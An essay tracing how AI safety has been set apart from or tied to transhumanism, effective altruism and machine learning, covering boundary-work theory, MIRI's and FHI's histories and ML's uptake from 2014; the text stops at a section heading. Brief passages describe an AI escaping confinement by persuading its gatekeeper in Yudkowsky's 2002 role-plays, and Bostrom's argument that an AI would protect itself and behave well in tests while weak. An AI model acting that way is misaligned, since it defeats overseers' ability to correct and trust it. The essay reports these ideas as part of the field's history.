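# How AI Safety Has Been Defined For and Against Transhumanism, Effective Altruism and Machine Learning

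## What boundary work is, and the groups involved

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers, critics, journalists and politicians argue about whether it is a branch of machine learning, an offshoot of transhumanism, a project of the effective altruism movement, or a field of its own. They also disagree about which harms it covers.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* online, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as an AI safety company.

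That quarrel is partly about conduct, such as whether Anthropic weakened its own safety pledges, and partly about who may use the word. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the statement accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public, so the company would lose something if the label were taken away. Sociologists call this kind of struggle boundary work, meaning efforts to draw, move or erase the line between fields in order to gain or deny authority, money or autonomy.

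### Gieryn's three forms

The idea comes from the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn instead studied how people draw the line in practice, such as when administrators include chemistry but not alchemy in the curriculum, or when the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. He asked which qualities scientists ascribe to science when they speak to the public, and what they stand to gain by doing so. He found three situations in which scientists draw this boundary.

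One is expansion into territory that another profession holds. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and university places for science, and he had to compete with the Church and with engineers. The Church had a strong influence on education. Engineers had built the steam engine and the telegraph, and many Britons concluded that technical progress did not need scientists. Tyndall described science as practical and empirical when he argued against the Church. He encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital while researchers compared death rates before and after, though nobody ran it. When his rivals were engineers, he described science as theoretical and pure, and as valuable for culture as Homer's *Iliad*. These descriptions are in tension, but Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of lying,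 since science really is both useful and pure, both empirical and theoretical. Tyndall emphasized whichever side contrasted better with the rival he faced.

Boundary work also occurs when a group expels its rivals as impostors, which Gieryn calls monopolization. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the phrenologist George Combe claimed to read character from the bumps on people's skulls, and until about 1820 he had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist. To end that reputation, the city's anatomists and their allies said that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton made measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh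 University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

This form is easy to find in current writing about AI. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that governments had ignored aviation engineers and instead paid bloggers and new graduates to study the danger of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones at people. Greenwood calls these imaginary experts "Drone Safety Researchers". The comparison separates real safety engineers from amateurs who have borrowed their title.

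The remaining form of boundary work protects a profession's autonomy from outsiders. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet military was profiting from open American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded that universities produce basic knowledge, while firms and agencies turn knowledge into hardware. It argued that the serious leaks came from equipment sales and espionage, so government should leave university research alone. The panel emphasized this distinction when it feared regulation but blurred it when it hoped for research money, stressing how much basic science contributes to technology.

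Gieryn's approach explains why people draw a line where they do, but not whether the line is in the right place. The Edinburgh anatomists had careers to protect, and phrenology was still wrong. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science, but particular claims can still be true or false. A reader who learns that an attack on AI safety serves somebody's budget has learned a motive for it, but still has to check whether the attack is correct.

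In Gieryn's cases scientists draw the boundaries, but in the disputes over AI, politicians and investors draw them too. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump, on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations tied to effective altruism. ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe.) Gieryn expected other professions to use the same style, and it fits here, although Sacks has a stake in what the government regulates rather than a discipline to defend.

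### Words that several groups share

Groups with different purposes also have to work together, and a blurry line between them can then be more useful than a sharp one. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied this kind of cooperation at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitats, and he depended on amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and a wealthy patron to get it. Few of them cared about his theories, but they cooperated through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and robust enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

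Maps of California are their clearest example. The amateurs' maps marked campsites, trails and places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline of the state but were shaded to show "life zones", an abstract ecological concept. Everyone could agree on preserving California without agreeing on what was interesting about it. Star and Griesemer's three other types of boundary object are repositories such as a museum collection, idealised descriptions such as the concept of a species, and standard forms such as the sheet a collector filled in for each animal.

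Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies the concept to "AI safety" by comparing two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety means keeping the risks of a system's ordinary operation acceptable, and the harms include discrimination and bias. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, safety means preventing mass casualties or huge financial damage. A model could meet either definition and fail the other. Wang nevertheless thinks the shared word helps people collaborate, and cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which grouped civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity under one heading.

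The concept of a boundary object fits less well than it appears to. Star and Griesemer required such an object to be useful to different groups, not just vague enough for them to share. A trapper who filled in Grinnell's form, for example, produced a specimen that a zoologist could use. It is hard to see how an audit for discrimination would be useful to an engineer who must show that a model cannot help cause mass deaths. The executive order is a better example than the two documents because several groups could find work of their own in it.

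*The MisAnthropic Statement* is also a good example, because its signatories can hardly all mean the same thing by "safe", yet they signed the same sentence. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of superintelligent AI; Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, an accelerationist movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible, with few restraints. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

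### The movements and the fields

Seven names recur in these disputes. Transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism are views about what people ought to do, and transhumanism and effective altruism are also movements. The rationalists are a social network. The other three are areas of research.

| Name | What it is | When it took shape | Associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | The view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, and the movement that promotes it | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the organised movement dates from the late 1980s | Max More, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce |
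| Rationalist community | The network that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, devoted to better reasoning and early to worry about AI | 2006 | Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism (EA) | A philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good | 2009, with the pledge group Giving What We Can; the name dates from 2011 | Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky |
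| Longtermism | The view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Bostrom made a central argument for it in 2003; the word dates from about 2017 | Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, William MacAskill |
| AI alignment | The part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend | Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI" from 2001; the present name spread from about 2014 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano |
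| AI safety | Research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI systems | Mid-2010s, as an organised field | Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei, Dan Hendrycks |
| AI ethics | Research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions | Mid-2010s, with its own conferences from 2018 | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Margaret Mitchell |

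The dates are approximate because views form gradually. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the two research fields took formal shape in the mid-2010s, with earlier roots in the philosophy of technology, the social study of science and the engineering of safe industrial systems. AI safety concentrated at first on alignment. AI ethics drew on an older tradition of studying what algorithms do to society, and grew once systems in use had begun to do visible harm. The main venues for AI ethics became two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

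Even a neutral definition of AI safety favors one view of what belongs in the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Under that definition, a study of racial bias in hiring software is AI safety research, and so is most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in AI safety often instead describe the goal as averting catastrophes from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Much of the concern with catastrophe is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Defining the field by existential risk excludes the hiring study.

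Names for the movements shift as well. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a critic with many friends among the rationalists, says he will call them "the EA formation", which merges two groups that the table lists separately. Around the same time, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause in EA, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development has for years received much more money. Both have a point, since the communities share members and institutions, and most EA giving does go to causes other than AI safety.

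### Four kinds of tie

Arguments about what AI safety "really" is usually rest on a connection between two groups. The groups may share people, funding, ideas or origins. Writers who have shown one of these connections often write as if they had shown the others.

In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, for example, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" on the grounds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the very first effective altruists. Torres then infers that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring EA billions of dollars. Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements that includes EA and transhumanism.

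The groups overlap in people. AFP's report describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days, and notes that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA advocate who also works at the company. It also says that Amodei now distances himself from the movement. A person's past involvement doesn't establish what several thousand colleagues think.

Funding needs to be documented separately from other connections between groups, and separately in each direction, because evidence that money went one way doesn't show that it went the other. In April 2022, Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, then the public face of EA and later convicted of fraud, had led a $580 million investment in the company. Torres predicts that money will go the other way, from Anthropic's shareholders to EA causes, but that depends on what the shareholders do with their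 gains.

Shared ideas are harder to show than either, because members of a movement differ among themselves. Olvera (2026), a member who went to an EA conference in 2017, says in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Olvera is defending the movement and offers no survey, so the size of that group remains uncertain. But even a modest number of such people would show that membership does not imply belief. Judging by associations alone would also misclassify Torres, one of EA's fiercest critics, as a supporter. In 2019 Torres had a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, and strongly disagreed when this colleague called effective altruism "the devil".

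*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism (EA), existential risk and AI safety came together in one community, which spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their ethnography as showing that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and had an outsized influence on policy. This is the best evidence for the claim that AI safety grew out of EA and neighbouring movements, but it covers only one community, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to leave parallel groups largely aside. AI safety also has other origins. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), who warned of "the dominance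 of the machine" in 1960, decades before anybody called themselves a rationalist or an effective altruist.

Knowing where a field's ideas came from also tells us little about the field today. Physiological psychologists adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, while keeping phrenologists out of their profession, and nobody now calls neuroscientists phrenologists.

The ties between EA and the AI companies can support opposite charges. Sacks presents organisations linked to EA as a lobby for tougher regulation of AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies to restrain them, and wants people he calls humanists to take the lead. Both can point to the same marriages, jobs and investments, but they disagree about what effective altruists do with these connections,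 and each would need separate evidence for his claim.

### What to ask of each dispute

Evidence can settle such claims if they are broken into four questions: who draws the line, against whom, on what evidence, and with what effect. The first three are easy to answer for Williams's article. He draws a line between humanists and effective altruists, citing the movement's closeness to AI companies and its openness to handing the future to AI.

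The effects of boundary work are much harder to establish. Combe's lost professorship is one of the clearest cases in history. Gieryn reports that British public spending on civil research had reached £2 million by 1914, but he says only that Tyndall's campaign "seems" to have helped. Tyndall had been dead for two decades by then, and much else had changed. The same difficulty arises with AI. *Whose Safety? (2026)*, an analysis of six years of published research, reports that AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook AI ethics. Boundary work may have contributed to that rise, but the arrival of far more capable AI systems may have too, and a count of papers cannot separate the two effects.

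## From transhumanist mailing lists to research institutes, 1990s to 2013

Two of the first organisations to study the dangers of superhuman AI grew out of the transhumanist email lists of the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The transhumanist origins of both are well documented, but it is harder to say how much transhumanism remained in them by 2013, since the founders had given up some of their early beliefs and kept others, including a few they seldom mentioned any more.

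### The mailing lists

The Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s, and in the 1990s they had a busy email list. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom remembers it as an unmoderated forum for discussing science fiction, future technologies and society, where a few ideas were interesting and much was silly or offensive. He posted there as a student in London. Anders Sandberg, later one of his first hires at FHI, was also an Extropian, and Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins on the list.

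In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to develop a transhumanism that academics would take seriously. Transhumanists were thus doing boundary work within their own movement well before anyone had to defend AI safety against the charge of being transhumanist.

Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. In this circle, the Singularity meant the point at which AI smarter than people begins to improve itself, after which nobody can predict what happens. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists, including the Extropians', on January 1, 2000. A month later he started SL4, a list for discussing transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. The name stands for "Shock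 Level Four", the top of his scale of how alarming people find ideas about the future.

The new institute also had organisational ties to transhumanism. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and gave talks on AI and existential risk at a conference on life extension. Its early donors were transhumanists and futurists, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia entry copied to a blog. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the institute's other ties. At the end of 2005, a larger donor, the investor Peter Thiel, offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts. The early institute was transhumanist in its people and ideas, and probably in its funding.

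### From building AI to fearing it

The institute originally set out to build smarter-than-human AI, whose development it now wants governments to stop. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It planned to design and teach a "seed AI", an AI able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first transhuman mind. On its history page, MIRI says the founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

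Yudkowsky later wrote a series of essays about why he had thought this was safe. As a teenager he had worked out his own code of ethics by reasoning, so he assumed that better reasoners would have better ethics. In an essay collected on Read the Sequences, he summarizes this belief as "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". By 1997 he wanted something firmer than this intuition, and *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes the argument he found. If anything truly has moral value, he reasoned, a superintelligence will discover it. If nothing does, a world in which AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one. Either way, building superintelligence could not be a mistake. The argument leaves out a third possibility, that things can matter to people without mattering to every intelligent mind.

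Yudkowsky moved from this view to alarm gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he was already asking "whether the creation of this mind will benefit the world", and he proposed design features to make an AI benevolent. At that stage he treated benevolence as an engineering task on the way to the Singularity. In 2002 he ran two role-playing experiments in which he played an AI confined to a box and another person played its gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out, which suggested that confining a clever AI would not be reliable.

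In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky dates the moment "when my folly broke" to his first full understanding of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Evolution is one, and it produces intricate designs without caring about anyone. If a superintelligence is another, we cannot infer from its power whether its goals are good. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he then realised that he had avoided revising his plans for six years, and that he had to "halt, melt, and catch fire" and admit he did not yet know how to build such a system safely.

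The dates are uncertain. MIRI puts the change between 2000 and 2003. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last step in 2003, while a reader of the 2008 essay refers to a realisation in "late 2002". Yudkowsky says he is not sure of the order of events, or even the year.

In 2008, people who urged caution about AI could still intend to build it themselves. In the comments under the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a careful group would lose the race and have no influence on the result. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems could not be separated: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He had seen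 other researchers press ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had found. They feared being overtaken, and he thought he should learn to ignore that fear. People who want to stop AI and people who want a careful group to build it first still disagree about this, and in 2008 both sides came from the same small group of readers.

The institute's official missions changed more slowly than its founder did. Timelines has collected them from its tax filings:

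| Years | Mission in the tax filings |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
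| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

Over these years the main verb in the institute's mission changed from "create" to "develop" to "ensure". But the institute was still helping to build AI several years after Yudkowsky changed his mind. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source project to create general AI. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. Even the 2013 mission allowed for the institute to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary". The account on MIRI's history page, in which the institute had turned most of its research to alignment by 2003, is slightly oversimplified.

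### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom worked through a university instead. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of him, he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, and they talked about existential risk and transhumanism. An FHI veteran said Martin was "blown away", though *The Misfit Prodigy* presents this as a story told by people at the institute. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers at FHI for three years.

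On the first version of its website, FHI said it would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Sandberg (2024) reprints this and later versions in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. By October 2007, FHI said only that technology would "affect the human condition in fundamental ways". A year later, its mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions for humanity", wording Sandberg calls blander. The 2008 version gave no hint that many of the institute's papers were about improving people.

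The work itself had changed much less. FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team studied ways to improve thinking and memory. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software, and it published a technical roadmap the next year. The work was academic because of the form its arguments took. One example is the "reversal test", which Bostrom and Toby Ord, later a founder of effective altruism, published in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence has to explain why the present level is the best one. Without a good explanation, the objection may be mere attachment to the status quo. Transhumanists can use this argument, but it can also interest philosophers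 who don't share their views.

FHI needed this kind of respectability. Money was short, outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and according to Sandberg the staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics could recognise. From November 2005 to July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and five books. They took on some of this work to pay the bills.

Existential risk had also started as a transhumanist subject. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that in 2001 Bostrom was writing about how nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. The resulting paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. FHI produced an Oxford University Press volume on the subject and, in 2008, held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where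 Yudkowsky spoke. The audience widened because people could worry about asteroids or pandemics without wanting to become posthuman.

By 2010 the enhancement work was ending. Sandberg says this was because its likely effects over the coming years looked minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, hired technical AI safety researchers that year and the next, and made AI one of its signature subjects while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and warns that his account "will not be unbiased". His explanation is still believable, because he says there was still great academic and public interest in the ethics of enhancement, so an institute that only wanted approval could have continued that work.

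### Selling the Summit and changing the name

Within a few months, the Singularity Institute gave up its conference and its rationality training to focus on research. Since 2006 it had run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine. On December 6, 2012, Singularity University (2012), a training organisation in California, announced that it had bought the conference. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that the institute had spent 12 years largely on "movement-building", and that the movement was now big enough for it to "pivot to research". The rationality training went to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale and said the conference had always been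 "off-topic" for the institute.

The sale also required a new name, because the buyer did not want people to confuse Singularity University with the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2013) gave this reason first when it announced the change on January 30, 2013. It also wanted a general name, because researchers surveyed in its market research had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, and MIRI noted that universities and bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute avoid this problem with very general names. The new name was also easy to spell and suited the move towards technical research.

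Transhumanism does not appear among these reasons. A post on the community blog LessWrong, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, came closer to mentioning it when it welcomed a name that would not give newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". The contract with Singularity University is enough to explain why the old name was dropped, so the renaming need not have been an attempt to hide the past. But the worry about sounding partisan looks like boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since MIRI wanted to recruit researchers who cared what their colleagues would think of their employer.

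MIRI also said that its mission, to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, "of course, remains the same". This fairly describes what the staff had wanted for some years, but it does not match MIRI's tax filings, which until then had listed the mission as developing such an intelligence.

MIRI did turn to mathematics. In November 2012 Yudkowsky and three others, including Paul Christiano, later a leading alignment researcher, had spent a week on a single problem at the institute's office in Berkeley. They wanted to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, and they judged that they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers. Further workshops on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" followed in 2013. Reflection here means a system's reasoning about its own reasoning, which an AI would have to get right before it could safely rewrite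 itself. In April MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach, and it explained that its new website gave the most prominent place to its research and research advisors.

Other pressures may have contributed to the renaming. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long explanation of why it would not recommend the institute to donors. Timelines credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the institute more professional and improving its relations with effective altruists and AI researchers. Mainstream computer scientists had already started to take notice under the old name, however. In December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

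### Which beliefs survived

MIRI began by trying to bring the Singularity forward, and it has since abandoned the belief that intelligence brings morality with it. In the orthogonality thesis, FHI formally claimed the opposite, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. MIRI now says that the default outcome of superintelligence is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem.

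MIRI still expects the Singularity, or something very like it. Its history page calls the invention of artificial superintelligence the most important event of the twenty-first century, and the halt it proposes would end once alignment is solved. This expectation was largely confined to transhumanists in 2000 but no longer is, so holding it today is poor evidence that someone is a transhumanist.

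Support for improving human beings also survived, but it became less prominent. A comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes Yudkowsky as writing in December 2002 that he would like to see research organisations pursue the enhancement of human intelligence, and would offer his ideas if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year. He said his institute was "for Artificial Intelligence" because nobody was giving enhancement enough attention while computers kept getting faster. On this account, AI was one of several routes to a transhumanist end. At FHI, Bostrom wrote in 2023 that he favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and selection, including for some uses that count as enhancement. FHI also helped run another workshop on brain emulation that year.

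The *December 2012 Newsletter* shows how gradual the change was. It announced the pivot to research, but also reported that the institute's media director had defended whole brain emulation against a sceptical biologist. Critics who say that AI safety is transhumanism under another name rely on such continuities. The continuities are real, but the institute also reversed its position on whether to build the machine.

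### The 1996 email

In 1996, during an exchange about offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom, then 23, wrote to the Extropians list that he liked uncompromisingly objective statements. His example was that Black people "are more stupid than whites", which he said he believed. He added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly, and used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear the sentence. He says he apologised within 24 hours.

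Émile Torres found the email more than 25 years later. Bostrom learned that it was about to be published, and on January 9, 2023 he published it himself with a new apology. He called the email "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care leads to unfair disparities, sometimes including in cognitive capacity. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing only that it was not his area and that he would leave the debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", then discussed his views on genetic screening and enhancement.

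Many readers, including some effective altruists, thought the apology made things worse. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, a post on the movement's forum, objected that an apology is no place for "an unrelated tangent about eugenics". Critics had already called longtermism eugenicist, citing Bostrom's concern about "dysgenic pressures", and Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email to that criticism. Torres and others treated the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism.

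The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write at 23 and of what people could post on the Extropians list. The apology is better evidence of what he thinks now. He supports enhancement, a transhumanist position he has argued for in journals for two decades. Critics found his refusal to take a view on genetics hardest to accept. Neither document is evidence of why other people became longtermists or whether arguments about AI risk are sound.

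Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it considered his apology sincere, and he went back to work.

### Why FHI closed

FHI closed on April 16, 2024, eight months after that decision, but its documented trouble started much earlier. In 2020, more than two years before the email resurfaced, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, but by mid-2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

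Each side blamed the other for the breakdown. Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and recalls that a small grant already approved by the funder and the university once took 308 emails to reach the institute's account. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough reports that staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI got its main funder, Open Philanthropy, to ask the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but the request was poorly received. Sandberg concedes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics.

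FHI did not close for lack of money. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had granted in 2018 remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire people and then stopped hiring. The faculty also does not seem to have objected to the subject itself, since the Global Priorities Institute, which did similar big-picture research in a more conventional academic style, stayed open there after FHI closed.

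In its public statement, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and, when he asked, said the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this account. Ough also reports a suspicion among former staff that the philosophers sabotaged a proposed move to the Faculty of Physics, but he does not present it as established, and the faculty's chair declined to comment.

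The email may still have damaged FHI. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues during the suspension, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone but its director. FHI therefore had no one to negotiate for it during seven months of its last year and a half.

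## Making AI safety a topic in machine learning, 2014 to 2026

By the time FHI closed in 2024, AI companies and computer science departments were employing people to work on the danger from AI that it had studied. That would have been an odd career choice ten years earlier. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and the community concerned with existential risk as "very fringe". Between 2014 and 2016 a few researchers restated the worry as a set of problems in machine learning. This got others in the field to listen, but people still argue about the drawbacks of restating it that way.

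### A book, a conference and a letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, consists almost entirely of argument. Bostrom reasons that an AI able to improve itself might soon escape human control, and that it could be extremely intelligent while pursuing almost any goal. Most goals would also give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Such an AI would have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

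Bostrom's book sold well, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But it gave machine learning researchers little to work on, because it was about a machine that nobody could build, and if Bostrom was right, experiments on weaker machines might give misleading results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, tried to bring together AI researchers and people worried about AI. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with people such as Bostrom and Musk, and kept journalists out. The open letter that followed recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. More than 8,000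 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a prominent sceptic about existential risk.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark wrote a longer document to go with the letter, and it grouped much of the technical work under four headings. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means protecting the system from attacks, and control means ensuring that people can still correct it once it is running. The document discussed superintelligence as a longer-term matter, so an engineer who dismissed the idea could still support the rest of the research. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

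### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a problem one day, but nobody had landed on Mars yet. He thought talk of evil machines distracted people from a nearer problem, the jobs AI would take.

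Russell answered this kind of objection in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. He also rejected the comparison with Mars because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He said AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

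Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not malice, so Ng's word "evil" missed the point. But Ng had a better case than Russell allowed. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what kind of AI would become powerful, so it was hard to say which preparations would help. Ng's assumption that the problem was remote has become harder to defend. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

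### From superintelligence to accidents

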